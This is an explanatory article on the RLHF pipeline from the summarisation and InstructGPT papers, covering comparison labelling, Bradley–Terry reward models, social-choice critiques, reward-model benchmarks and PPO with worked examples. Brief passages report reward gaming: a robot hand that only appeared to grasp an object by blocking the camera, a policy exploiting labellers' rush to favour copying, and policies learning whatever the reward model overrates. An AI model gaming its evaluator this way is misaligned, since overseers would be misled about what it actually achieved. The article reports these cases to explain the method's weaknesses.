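# The RLHF pipeline of Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al., and how far it transfers to image generation

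## What is the pipeline, and what was it built to fix?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a generative model on human judgement. People compare the model's outputs, a second network learns to predict which output they will prefer, and reinforcement learning then trains the generator to produce outputs that the second network scores highly. Two papers from OpenAI gave the method its standard form. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used it to summarise Reddit posts, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used it to make the language model GPT-3 follow written instructions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls their sequence of steps the canonical RLHF pipeline.

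### The trouble with imitation

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text, training it to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). They commonly follow this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on chosen example outputs such as human-written summaries. In both stages, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss at each position is −log p, where p is the probability of the token that the human writer used.

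The loss depends only on the probability the model gives to each token of the human summary. Suppose the summary contains the words "cycling to the beach", and the model gives "cycling" a probability of one half. The loss on that word is log 2, about 0.69, whether the other half goes to "biking", which is acceptable, or "driving", which is false. True words appear more often than false ones over many examples, so training does favour them, but the objective never penalises an invented fact more than a synonym. Stiennon and colleagues add that likelihood training pushes the model to imitate every demonstration, including the bad ones. Training also differs from use, because the model learns to predict each token from a human-written beginning but in use continues its own text, including its mistakes.

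The gap is even wider for a general assistant. Ouyang and colleagues point out that predicting the next token on a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a model fresh from pretraining, which might continue "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and then Italy, a reasonable guess about what comes next in a document.

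Picking the best outputs with an automatic measure, without changing the training, would not reliably find the summaries people prefer. The usual measure, ROUGE, counts the words and short phrases that a summary shares with a human-written reference. It has the same weakness as the training, since "biking" and "driving" both fail to match "cycling". Stiennon and colleagues checked ROUGE against labellers, the people they paid to compare summaries. When both summaries came from supervised models, ROUGE agreed with the labeller about 57% of the time. When both came from their model trained on human feedback, which wrote better summaries, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

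### Policies, rewards and episodes

Reinforcement learning trains a model using only a number, the reward, that measures how good an outcome was, so it needs no example of the right answer. The model being trained is the policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible next action. For a language model, the action is the next token. An episode is one complete attempt, made up of one prompt (the input text) and one response. Lambert notes how much this simplifies the usual setting, in which an agent acts repeatedly in an environment that changes in response. Here, a finished summary doesn't affect which post comes next. The quality score also arrives only once, for the whole response and not for each token.

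The pipeline also measures how far training has moved the policy from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model before that training. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. To estimate it, one samples outputs from the policy, divides the probability the policy gives each output by the probability the reference model gives it, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the policy concentrates on outputs that the reference model would rarely produce. The pipeline penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model by subtracting a KL penalty from the reward.

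A text generator adds one token at a time without revising earlier ones, whereas an image generator revises the whole image at every step. The text generator computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one, appends it, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The leading image generators are mostly diffusion models, which *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) explains in terms of two processes. A forward process adds random noise to a training image in small steps until no trace of the original remains, and a neural network learns to reverse this process. To make a new image, the generator starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song et al., 2025) describes this as coarse-to-fine refinement, with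 broad structure first and detail later. The series of partly denoised images is called the denoising trajectory. The closely related flow-matching models learn a velocity field that carries noise to images, normally with no randomness after the starting noise.

### From backflips to summaries

Modern RLHF began with simulated robots and video games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed people two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A network learned a reward from the answers while the agent trained on the latest version of that reward. With 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results on Atari games, which used 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed.

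The more interesting case was a backflip, for which no reward function existed. Training it took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) adds that the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick and got a less elegant flip. Like a backflip, a good summary is easy to judge but hard to specify.

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people gave these more consistently than numerical scores. They also found that feedback has to continue during training. When they collected it only at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward is also limited by what the judges can see. One robot hand that was meant to grasp an object moved between the object and the camera, so it only appeared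 to be grasping it.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to language, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Labellers chose the best of four outputs, and 5,000 choices were enough for simple matters of style. Labellers preferred the tuned model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time when the aim was a happy tone, and 86% of the time when it was vivid description.

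Summarisation took 60,000 choices and went less well. Here the researchers collected labels online: labellers judged fresh samples from the policy while it trained, and the researchers retrained the reward model as the labels accumulated. The policy mostly learned to copy, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. Labellers still preferred its summaries to the human-written references for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but they liked a baseline that copies the first three sentences even better.

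Copying won partly because it is the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model, 26 from the copying policy were accurate, compared with 8 from the supervised model. Accuracy does not explain why labellers also ranked copied text above the human references, which the researchers considered accurate and better at conveying the overall message. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) attributes this to haste, since labellers can work very quickly by the rule "if the summary copies, then select it". The agreement rates fit this explanation. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, two researchers agreed 61% of the time, while a researcher and a labeller agreed 38% of the time. Chance would give 25%.

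So the optimisation had worked, but the labels were at fault. A bug in the same project gave a cruder example of successful optimisation towards the wrong goal. It flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, and while the researchers slept, the model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text, which the instructions told labellers to rate lowest.

Online collection had made the labelling problem worse. Labellers had to return judgements within about half an hour, and researchers often discovered bad work only after a training run had finished. Ziegler and colleagues therefore recommended collecting labels in large batches, and Stiennon and colleagues did so. According to OpenAI's web post on the summarisation project, the team paid about 80 contractors by the hour, regardless of how many summaries they evaluated, which removed one motive to rush. The researchers trained the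 contractors, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their agreement. Labellers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so the earlier gap between labellers and researchers had closed. These figures do not compare directly with the earlier 38%, because they come from choices between two summaries, where chance agreement is 50%.

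Ouyang and colleagues then extended the method from a single task to whatever customers typed into a trial version of OpenAI's service, including requests for stories, ideas, answers and rewritten text. They called the result InstructGPT. Lambert recalls that when OpenAI released ChatGPT, it said it had used the same methods with slight differences in data collection.

### The sequence on one post

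One of the Reddit posts that Stiennon and colleagues print can illustrate the whole pipeline. A young man writes that he has his first ever date tomorrow, although he once had a girlfriend for three years without any actual dating. He and a girl he met at a festival will cycle to the beach. He is nervous and wants tips on what to bring and do.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. The researchers trained a pretrained model on about 123,000 posts, each paired with a short summary by the post's author. The author's summary of this post mentions a first date "after 3 years in a relationship", which a reader could easily misunderstand, so it is a fair example of what a model learns to imitate. The supervised model's summary includes the beach, the girl and the request for advice, but omits the nerves and the fact that this is a first date.

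Next, labellers see a post with two summaries of it and choose the better one. The summaries come from several sources, including the current policy, the supervised model and the post's original author. Suppose a labeller compares the supervised model's summary with one that does mention the first date and the nerves, and picks the second. That choice is one of about 64,000 used to train the reward model, a network that takes a post and a summary and returns a single score. Training teaches the network to score the preferred summary higher than the rejected one.

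In the last stage, the policy starts as a copy of the supervised model, writes a summary, and receives the reward model's score minus the KL penalty. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient algorithm, then makes the tokens of better-than-expected summaries more probable and those of worse ones less so. According to OpenAI's post, training took one million episodes, roughly fifteen times the number of human comparisons, which is why the reward model scores the summaries in place of the labellers. The trained policy's summary of the beach post includes the first ever date, the cycle ride, the request for tips and the nerves. The researchers picked this example because it is short, so it illustrates the stages but is not evidence of quality.

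The two papers number the stages differently. Ouyang and colleagues count supervised fine-tuning as step 1, collecting comparisons and training the reward model as step 2, and PPO as step 3. Stiennon and colleagues start from the supervised model, so their three steps are collecting comparisons, training the reward model and optimising the policy. Both papers describe a loop in which the new policy's outputs go back to the labellers, but neither team followed it strictly. Stiennon and colleagues kept changing their procedures as labels accumulated, and most of the comparisons in the InstructGPT work involved outputs from supervised models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that developers rarely stop at a single pass in production.

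Stiennon and colleagues expected the method to suit any task where people can compare samples, and named speech synthesis and music generation among the candidates. Four components would have to transfer to images: the comparisons, the reward model, the policy gradient and the KL penalty. Comparisons require only that people can look at two outputs and choose one. The reward model requires a network that can already interpret the outputs it scores. The policy gradient and the KL penalty, as the two papers formulate them, both require the probability of each action the generator takes. A language model provides this probability for every token, but it is much less obvious what the equivalent would be for a model that generates an image from noise.

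## How do human comparisons become a reward?

The reward model has to score outputs that no person has read, and its accuracy depends first on the human choices it learns from.

### Collecting the comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues gathered 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They first compared many summaries themselves, discussed disagreements with a few early labellers, and then drafted instructions for a larger group. New labellers did a paid training round, in which the website sometimes showed them immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

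Labellers read the summaries before the post and wrote down what they took each one to mean. This order exposed ambiguities, because someone who already knows the story can easily miss that a summary is vague. The labellers then read the post and used a nine-point scale to mark which summary they preferred and how confident they were. The training loss used only which summary they preferred.

The 77% agreement between labellers and researchers mentioned earlier comes from pairs of summaries by one supervised model. Over the whole training set, the team estimated this agreement at 73%, and labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time. Agreement ranged from about 85%, for the best labellers on the easiest pairs, to about 65%, for the weakest labellers comparing two samples from the same trained policy.

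One hard case concerned a woman anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. The first summary mentioned doubts she never expressed about trying on dresses. The second was accurate but left out most of the story, mentioning only that she might cry and offend her future mother-in-law. Four labellers chose the first and three the second.

Much of the disagreement was error, though. Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, and researchers who discussed the comparisons with each other agreed about 95% of the time. The team still usually collected one label per comparison, because that gave more comparisons for the same work. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but including them was better than omitting them. Excluding the workers with poorer agreement did not help.

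Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors. Their prompts covered far more ground and sometimes touched on sensitive subjects, so they screened candidates on how well they flagged sensitive text, ranked outputs and answered sensitive prompts. The three training stages used separate sets of prompts:

| Stage | Training prompts | Who wrote the prompts | What labellers added |
|---|---|---|---|
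| Supervised fine-tuning | about 13,000 | mostly labellers | an example answer |
| Reward model | about 33,000 | mostly customers | a ranking of 4 to 9 outputs |
| PPO | about 31,000 | customers only | nothing |

Labellers had to write the first prompts because customers rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3. A labeller scored each output from 1 to 7 and then ranked them all, with ties allowed. Labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The reward model learned from rankings that put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluations the researchers asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because they cared more about those.

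### From choices to scores

The statistical model behind the reward is much older than language models. Bradley and Terry proposed it in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. As Lambert sets it out, each item has a hidden positive strength, and the probability that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as e raised to a score, and dividing top and bottom by A's strength, gives

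P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B.

The reward model's predicted probability that a labeller picks output A over output B is the logistic function of A's score minus B's. The score difference is therefore the logarithm of the predicted odds that the labeller picks A. The training loss on each comparison is −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the choice the labeller made. This loss has the same form as the one in supervised fine-tuning, with the labeller's choice in place of the next token.

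Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to the beach summary that mentions the young man's nerves, and 0.2 to the one that omits them. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a labeller prefers the first is 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller picks the first summary and 1.31 if they pick the second. Training then moves the two scores in proportion to the probability the model gave to the choice the labeller didn't make, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so a less expected choice changes the scores more.

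If 73 in 100 labellers would choose the first summary, the average loss is lowest when that summary scores 1 point higher than the second. A wider gap would reduce the loss on the 73 choices by less than it would raise the loss on the other 27. The gap between two scores therefore estimates how often people would choose one output over the other.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing and training leaves the zero point arbitrary. After training, both teams shifted the scores so that human-written text averaged zero. Stiennon et al. used the reference summaries for this, and Ouyang et al. used the labellers' example answers. The shift does not change the order of any outputs, but it lets a score be read relative to human-written text. A score of 0.5 below the reference average implies odds of about 1.6 to 1 against an output when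 it is compared with an average reference. Scores are still not fully comparable between prompts, because labellers only compared outputs for the same prompt.

The reward model is a modified language model. Stiennon and colleagues copied their supervised summariser and added a layer that turns its final internal state into one number. The reward model can therefore already process posts and summaries when its training begins, and only has to learn how people judge them.

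### Training on whole rankings

A labeller who ranks several outputs produces many comparisons after reading the prompt once. Four outputs give 6 pairs and nine give 36, so the 33,000 prompts produced between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, before Ouyang and colleagues dropped the ties. At first they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass. With nine outputs, each output appears in eight pairs, so the model could be trained on the same text in eight separate updates and begin to memorise it.

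To prevent overfitting, Ouyang et al. treated all the pairs from one prompt as a single batch element. For a prompt with nine outputs, the network scores each output once, and the average loss over all 36 pairs goes into the same update. Dividing by the number of pairs keeps a prompt with nine outputs from counting six times as much as a prompt with four. The change saved computation and gave much better accuracy on held-out comparisons. Each batch held 64 prompts, and so up to 2,304 comparisons.

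Ouyang et al. used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size, up to 175 billion parameters. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable. This was a particular problem because PPO also needs a value function, a network that predicts the reward still to come, which they started from a copy of the reward model. Using 175 billion parameters for both networks would also have required much more compute. In preliminary experiments, the smaller reward models led to equally strong policies.

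### What the reward models learned

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, and each doubling of model size added about 1.8. Over the ranges they tested, increasing the data eightfold added roughly 3 points, and increasing model size eightyfold added roughly 11.

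Disagreement among labellers limits how accurate the reward model can be. On pairs from the larger supervised model, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model matched the labeller's choice 69.7% of the time, while labellers matched each other 70.8% of the time. On pairs from the policy trained with human feedback, whose summaries were harder to tell apart, the reward model's rate fell to 62.3% and the labellers' rate to about 60%.

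To find out what affected the scores, the researchers asked labellers to improve existing summaries with small edits. The reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the researchers swapped who did what in a summary, the reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. ROUGE, which measures word overlap, could hardly detect such swaps because the words stay almost the same.

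The reward model was biased towards longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary but made it shorter, the model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. When the edit made the summary longer, both preferred it about 89% of the time, according to the appendix, whose figures differ slightly from those in the main text. The model had learned that longer summaries are usually better, which was often true in this task, but it overgeneralised.

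The reward models also made odder errors. Given a post's title and the same title repeated twice, the larger model preferred the single title only 58% of the time. The smaller one usually gave a summary a higher score when "What should I do?" was added at the end, even on a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice. About two thirds of the training posts were about relationships, where such requests are common, so the model probably learned to associate the phrase with quality. When a labeller corrected "lost a good friend" to "lost a good phone" in a case where a friend had smashed the writer's phone, the score dropped by 0.64. Such errors matter more once a policy trains on the score, because it can learn to produce whatever the reward model overrates.

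To test whether their reward model had only learned the tastes of particular labellers, Ouyang and colleagues split the labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, repeating this for each group. The models predicted the preferences of labellers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy, and those of held-out labellers with 69.6%. The small drop suggests that the models had learned preferences the labellers shared. But all the labellers came from the same screened team and worked under the same instructions, so the test provides little evidence about people outside that team.

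### One score for people who disagree

A 73–27 split can arise because everyone leans slightly towards A and sometimes picks B by mistake, or because 73% firmly want A and 27% firmly want B. The Bradley–Terry model assigns a score difference of 1 in both cases. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some labels may not reflect any real preference, because annotators had to choose even when they had none.

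The sharpest criticism comes from voting theory. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey a theorem about what the training does when people hold conflicting views. Take an output's win rate to be how often a random person prefers it to a random rival from the pool of outputs being compared. This is its Borda score, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. With unlimited data, and a reward model free to give any output any score, Bradley–Terry training ranks outputs exactly by Borda score. The proof is short:

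1. At the minimum of the loss, no small change to an output's score can help. This requires the output's average predicted chance of winning to equal its actual win rate.
2. The predicted chance of winning rises with the score.
3. So the output with the higher win rate always has the higher score.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. Across all the pairwise comparisons, red gets 7 wins, blue 6 and green 2, so red receives the highest reward, although three of the five people prefer blue to everything else. The result also depends on which outputs the labellers see. If green had not been in the pool, blue would have beaten red by 3 to 2. Halpern and colleagues describe a related problem for language models, whose samples often include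 many rewordings of one answer. Adding these near-copies to the pool can change the scores.

However, there is a good case for choosing red. It is nobody's last choice, while blue is the last choice of two people, and a single assistant for everybody may be right to offer a compromise. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the Borda rule has strong guarantees in classical voting theory, including that A ranks above B if everyone prefers A to B. The drawback, as Halpern and colleagues explain, is that widely acceptable but bland answers can beat distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

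*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that the average benefit people would get from the best available output is at most (β/2 × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)))² times what they get from the Borda winner, where β measures how closely people's choices follow their own interests. This limit is about 1.2 for β = 1 and 6.4 for β = 5. Some noise in people's choices helps, because how often they choose an output then reflects how much they value it.

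Another reply is that RLHF does respect pairwise majorities if one person labels each comparison, a result by Xiao and colleagues reported in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026). Both OpenAI teams mostly collected labels this way. But when there is only one label, the majority is just that label. In the colour example, a lone labeller comparing red with blue would choose red two times in five, so the guarantee seems to apply more to the labels collected than to the population they came from.

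The problem of aggregation matters more for some tasks than for others. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) argues that ignoring it is reasonable only if evaluators do not meaningfully disagree. Summarisation nearly meets that condition, since researchers who discussed a comparison almost always came to agree. A general assistant is a harder case. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites PRISM, a study of 1,500 participants from 75 countries, which found that preferences about AI behaviour are subjective and depend on context. Ouyang and colleagues write that no system can match everyone's preferences at once, and that when a text mainly affects a minority group, that group's judgement might deserve extra weight. They also concede that, because most comparisons had only one label, they could not see where their labellers disagreed.

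Ouyang and colleagues had rankings of four to nine outputs but broke them into pairs for training, so their loss may not have used all the information in the data. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), choices between pairs cannot reveal which types of labeller exist in a mixed group, because identifying them requires rankings of at least three outputs.

Researchers have tried several replacements for the single score. Some reward models output a distribution, whose spread can show that an answer is contested. Others add a hidden variable for each labeller. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) notes that one such method requires knowing who gave each label. The gains are not always large. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes an earlier model with both a mean and a variance that performed about as well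 as plain Bradley–Terry. A simpler approach is to keep the single score and let users state what they want in the prompt. The same output can then score differently for different users because their prompts differ, provided the reward model is sensitive to the request.

### Text reward models in 2025 and 2026

Many developers still build reward models much as the two OpenAI teams did, with a scalar output on a language model and the Bradley–Terry loss, but they start from stronger models. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained many such reward models under controlled conditions and found that the starting model mattered greatly in some areas. For example, reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model judged mathematics better than ones built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. They also found that two passes over the data sometimes worked better than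 one, whereas Ouyang and colleagues had found that extra passes quickly led to overfitting.

The main alternative is the generative reward model, a language model that writes an assessment before giving a verdict. Developers can train one for the purpose or prompt a general model to act as judge. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026) compare the two types in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*. Scalar models are efficient and their scores have a probabilistic meaning, but they rely on superficial cues that fail on complex or unfamiliar tasks. Generative models make more robust judgements because they reason first, but their written verdicts are less flexible than scalar scores. The paper's hybrid model learns to write the reasoning that makes its final scalar score most accurate, and it outperformed scalar, generative and earlier hybrid models in their tests.

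Benchmarks test whether a reward model scores the better answer higher. Good models now have little room to improve on RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark, where *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) lists a score of 93.7% for an 8-billion-parameter scalar model. The same model scores 82.6% on RM-Bench, which tests for subtle errors and for bias towards style, and 73.4% on JudgeBench, which uses harder tasks with objective answers.

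RewardBench 2 made the test harder by having models pick the best of four answers, so that guessing scores 25%, and by using mostly new prompts from real users. Models scored about 20 points lower than on the original. In the 2025 results, an 8-billion-parameter scalar model led with 84.1%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much more general model prompted as a judge, scored 79.5%, though it was better at mathematics, with 89.8% against 77.6%. Both were weakest at checking precise instructions, such as a request to avoid the letter "u".

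These benchmarks assume that one answer is best for everyone. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether reward models adjust when the prompt signals a particular preference. They wrote four answers to the same question in different styles, then a prompt to suit each one. For "armed robbery", one prompt asked for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to teenagers at a community workshop. The best of 24 reward models picked the right answer from a pair 70% of the time and from all four 49% of the time, so stating a preference in the prompt doesn't reliably lead a reward model to choose the answer that fits it.

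A reward model's benchmark accuracy is also an imperfect guide to how useful it is for training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues found that their own benchmark predicted performance well when they used the reward model only to pick the best of 16 finished answers, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models. But when they used PPO to train the same policy with each of 17 reward models, every reasonably good one gave about the same result, although their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5.

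The relationship between reward model and policy mattered more. If the reward model came from a different model family than the policy, or was trained on different kinds of prompts, the trained policy was much worse, even when the reward model had a top score. The two OpenAI teams had avoided the mismatch in model family by building both from the same one. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to train their own model with a leading reward model's recipe instead of downloading the finished reward model.

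## How does PPO train a text generator on that reward?

Once the reward model is ready, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains the policy on its scores without any further human judgements.

### One training iteration

Training repeats the same cycle hundreds or thousands of times. Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, of a course on RLHF, sets it out as code. In words, it goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of prompts, for example 512 Reddit posts.
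2. Have the current policy write a response to each one, and store the probability it gave to every token it chose.
3. Give each finished response to the reward model, which returns one score.
4. Give the same responses to the reference model, and charge a KL penalty at every token.
5. Estimate each token's advantage, which is how much better things went from that token on than the value function had predicted.
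6. Update the policy so that tokens with positive advantages become more probable and tokens with negative ones less probable. Update the value function so that its predictions come closer to what happened. Then start again with the new policy.

The cycle uses four networks, two of which never change:

| Network | Job | Starts as | During PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | writes the responses | the supervised model | trained |
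| Value function | predicts the reward still to come at each token | a copy of the reward model | trained |
| Reward model | scores finished responses | the model trained on comparisons | frozen |
| Reference model | supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | the supervised model | frozen |

Holding all four networks at once takes a lot of memory. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Lambert puts the weights at about 14 gigabytes per network, or 56 in total, not counting anything else that training has to store.

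The KL penalty at each token is β × (log of the policy's probability − log of the reference model's probability), where β sets the penalty's strength. Suppose the policy gives the word "nervous" a probability of 0.20 and the reference model gives it 0.10. With the β of 0.05 that Stiennon et al. used, the penalty is 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035. If the two probabilities were swapped, the penalty would be about −0.035, which would increase the reward. The penalties for all the tokens in a response add up to β times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for that response to the reference model's, which is the penalty term in both papers' reward formulas.

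Every token receives a small penalty or bonus, and the last token also receives the reward model's score. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes this as still the usual arrangement.

### From a score to a change in the policy

A small change to the policy's weights makes a given summary slightly more or less likely, but does not improve the summary itself. Training therefore has to adjust the probabilities of summaries, using the policy gradient formula.

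The policy generates response y with probability π(y), and R(y) is the reward for that response. The average reward is the sum of π(y) × R(y) over all possible responses, and its gradient (the direction in which to move the weights) is the sum of R(y) × ∇π(y). There are too many possible responses to compute this sum directly. But ∇π(y) equals π(y) × ∇log π(y), so the gradient is also the average of R(y) × ∇log π(y) over responses that the policy generates, and a batch of those responses is enough to estimate it.

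The calculation uses the reward only as a number, so it doesn't matter how the reward model computed it. It also needs the probability of each response, which is easy to get for text because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The result looks much like supervised fine-tuning on the model's own outputs, with each output weighted by its reward.

Raw rewards make poor weights, however. If every summary in a batch scores between 3 and 5, the update pushes all of them up, and the model needs many samples to learn to prefer the 5s over the 3s. Subtracting a baseline, such as the expected reward for that prompt, reduces this problem. It does not bias the gradient, because probabilities sum to one, so the average of ∇log π(y) is zero and remains zero when multiplied by any fixed baseline. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. A summary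 that scores above the baseline becomes more likely, and one that scores below it becomes less likely even if its raw score was positive.

### How a reward at the end reaches the early tokens

The reward model says nothing about a half-written summary, yet some tokens deserve more credit than others. The value function helps to divide the credit. At each point in a response it predicts the total reward still to come, and when a new token changes that prediction, the change is evidence about the token. With no discount, meaning that later reward counts as much as immediate reward, the surprise at token t is

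δ(t) = reward at t + prediction after t − prediction before t.

After the final token nothing more is to come, so the prediction there is zero. Generalised advantage estimation, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed for simulated walking robots, adds up the surprises from token t onwards and gives later ones less weight:

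A(t) = δ(t) + λ δ(t+1) + λ² δ(t+2) + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. Take an invented ending to the beach summary, "I'm nervous.", followed by the end marker. Suppose that the value function predicts a reward of 0.4 before "I'm", still 0.4 after it, 0.9 after "nervous" and 1.0 after the full stop, and that the reward model then gives 1.2. Leaving out the KL charges, the advantages are:

| Token | Advantage, λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
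|---|---|---|---|
| I'm | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| nervous | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| full stop | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| end marker | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With λ = 0, each token gets credit only for the change in prediction that it caused. This is precise if the value function is accurate but misleading otherwise. With λ = 1, the predictions in between cancel out, and the advantage is the reward that followed minus the prediction before the token. "I'm" then gets credit for the good word after it. This evens out over many samples, since "I'm" will sometimes precede a worse word, but the individual estimates are noisy. Values of λ between 0 and 1 reduce this noise but make the estimates depend more on the value function. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.95.

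At that setting, the value function's prediction error at the end of a 48-token summary enters the first token's advantage with a weight of 0.95⁴⁷, or about 9%. Most of the signal about the final score therefore has to reach early tokens through the value function's predictions at nearby tokens. During training, the value function learns which openings tend to lead to high or low scores, so its predictions rise or fall as soon as one appears.

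Ouyang and colleagues nevertheless describe the task as a bandit, a problem with a single decision and an immediate reward. Each episode is one prompt and one response, so the whole response counts as a single action. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that one can view RLHF either this way or with each next token as an action and the text so far as the situation.

The two descriptions are compatible because they share an objective and because appending a token has only one possible result, the old text plus that token. Working at the token level is a choice about how to estimate the gradient. The later algorithm GRPO, for example, gives every token in a response the same advantage and so needs no value function.

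### Clipping the update

Generating text is slow, so PPO updates the policy several times on each batch of responses. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that generated them. PPO corrects for the difference with a ratio, which is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the batch was generated. The objective multiplies this ratio by the advantage, and its gradient equals the policy gradient before the first update on the batch.

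Left alone, that objective would reward the policy for raising the probability of a good token as far as possible on the strength of one sample. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, therefore clip it. For each token, the objective is the smaller of

ratio × A and (ratio held between 1 − ε and 1 + ε) × A,

with ε commonly set to 0.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.20 when the policy wrote the batch, and updates have since raised it to 0.26. The ratio is 1.3, above the limit of 1.2.

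If the advantage is +2, the two quantities are 2.6 and 2.4, and the objective takes the smaller, 2.4. The objective reached that value when the probability reached 0.24 and stays there if the probability rises further, so training on this token no longer raises its probability.

If the advantage is −2, the quantities are −2.6 and −2.4, and the objective uses −2.6, the unclipped value. The token did badly but has become more probable, presumably because an update meant for other tokens changed the same weights. The objective keeps pushing its probability down until it reaches 0.16, where the ratio is 0.8.

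Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability past the limit, but updates on other tokens can still push it there. Clipping has no effect until the policy has changed. With only one update per batch, the ratio is always 1 and PPO reduces to the plain policy gradient. Stiennon and colleagues went over each batch four times. Ouyang and colleagues went over each batch once but split it into eight minibatches, so clipping could take effect from the second minibatch.

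Schulman and colleagues tested ways of limiting policy updates on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. With no limit on the updates, the average was −0.39, worse than random, because training failed badly on one task. Penalising the KL divergence from the previous policy, instead of clipping, gave averages between 0.62 and 0.74.

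PPO's clipping limits how far the policy moves from the version that generated the current batch. This limit resets with every batch, so the policy could still drift a long way over hundreds of batches. The KL penalty in the RLHF reward discourages that drift because it always measures distance from the same frozen reference model.

The ratio is arguably the wrong thing to limit in a language model, because the vocabulary is huge and most tokens are very unlikely at any given point. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. Its ratio is 100, so PPO clips it heavily, although its probability has risen by less than one percentage point. A token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.81, just inside the usual clipping range, although its probability has fallen by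 19 points.

PPO's ratio clipping slows the learning of rare tokens while allowing large shifts in common ones. One alternative estimates the total shift in probability at each position and blocks the update when that shift is too large. It trained more stably than GRPO, which uses the same ratio clipping as PPO, and reached better results on competition mathematics. The paper proposing it still calls PPO the standard algorithm for fine-tuning language models.

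### A separate value network

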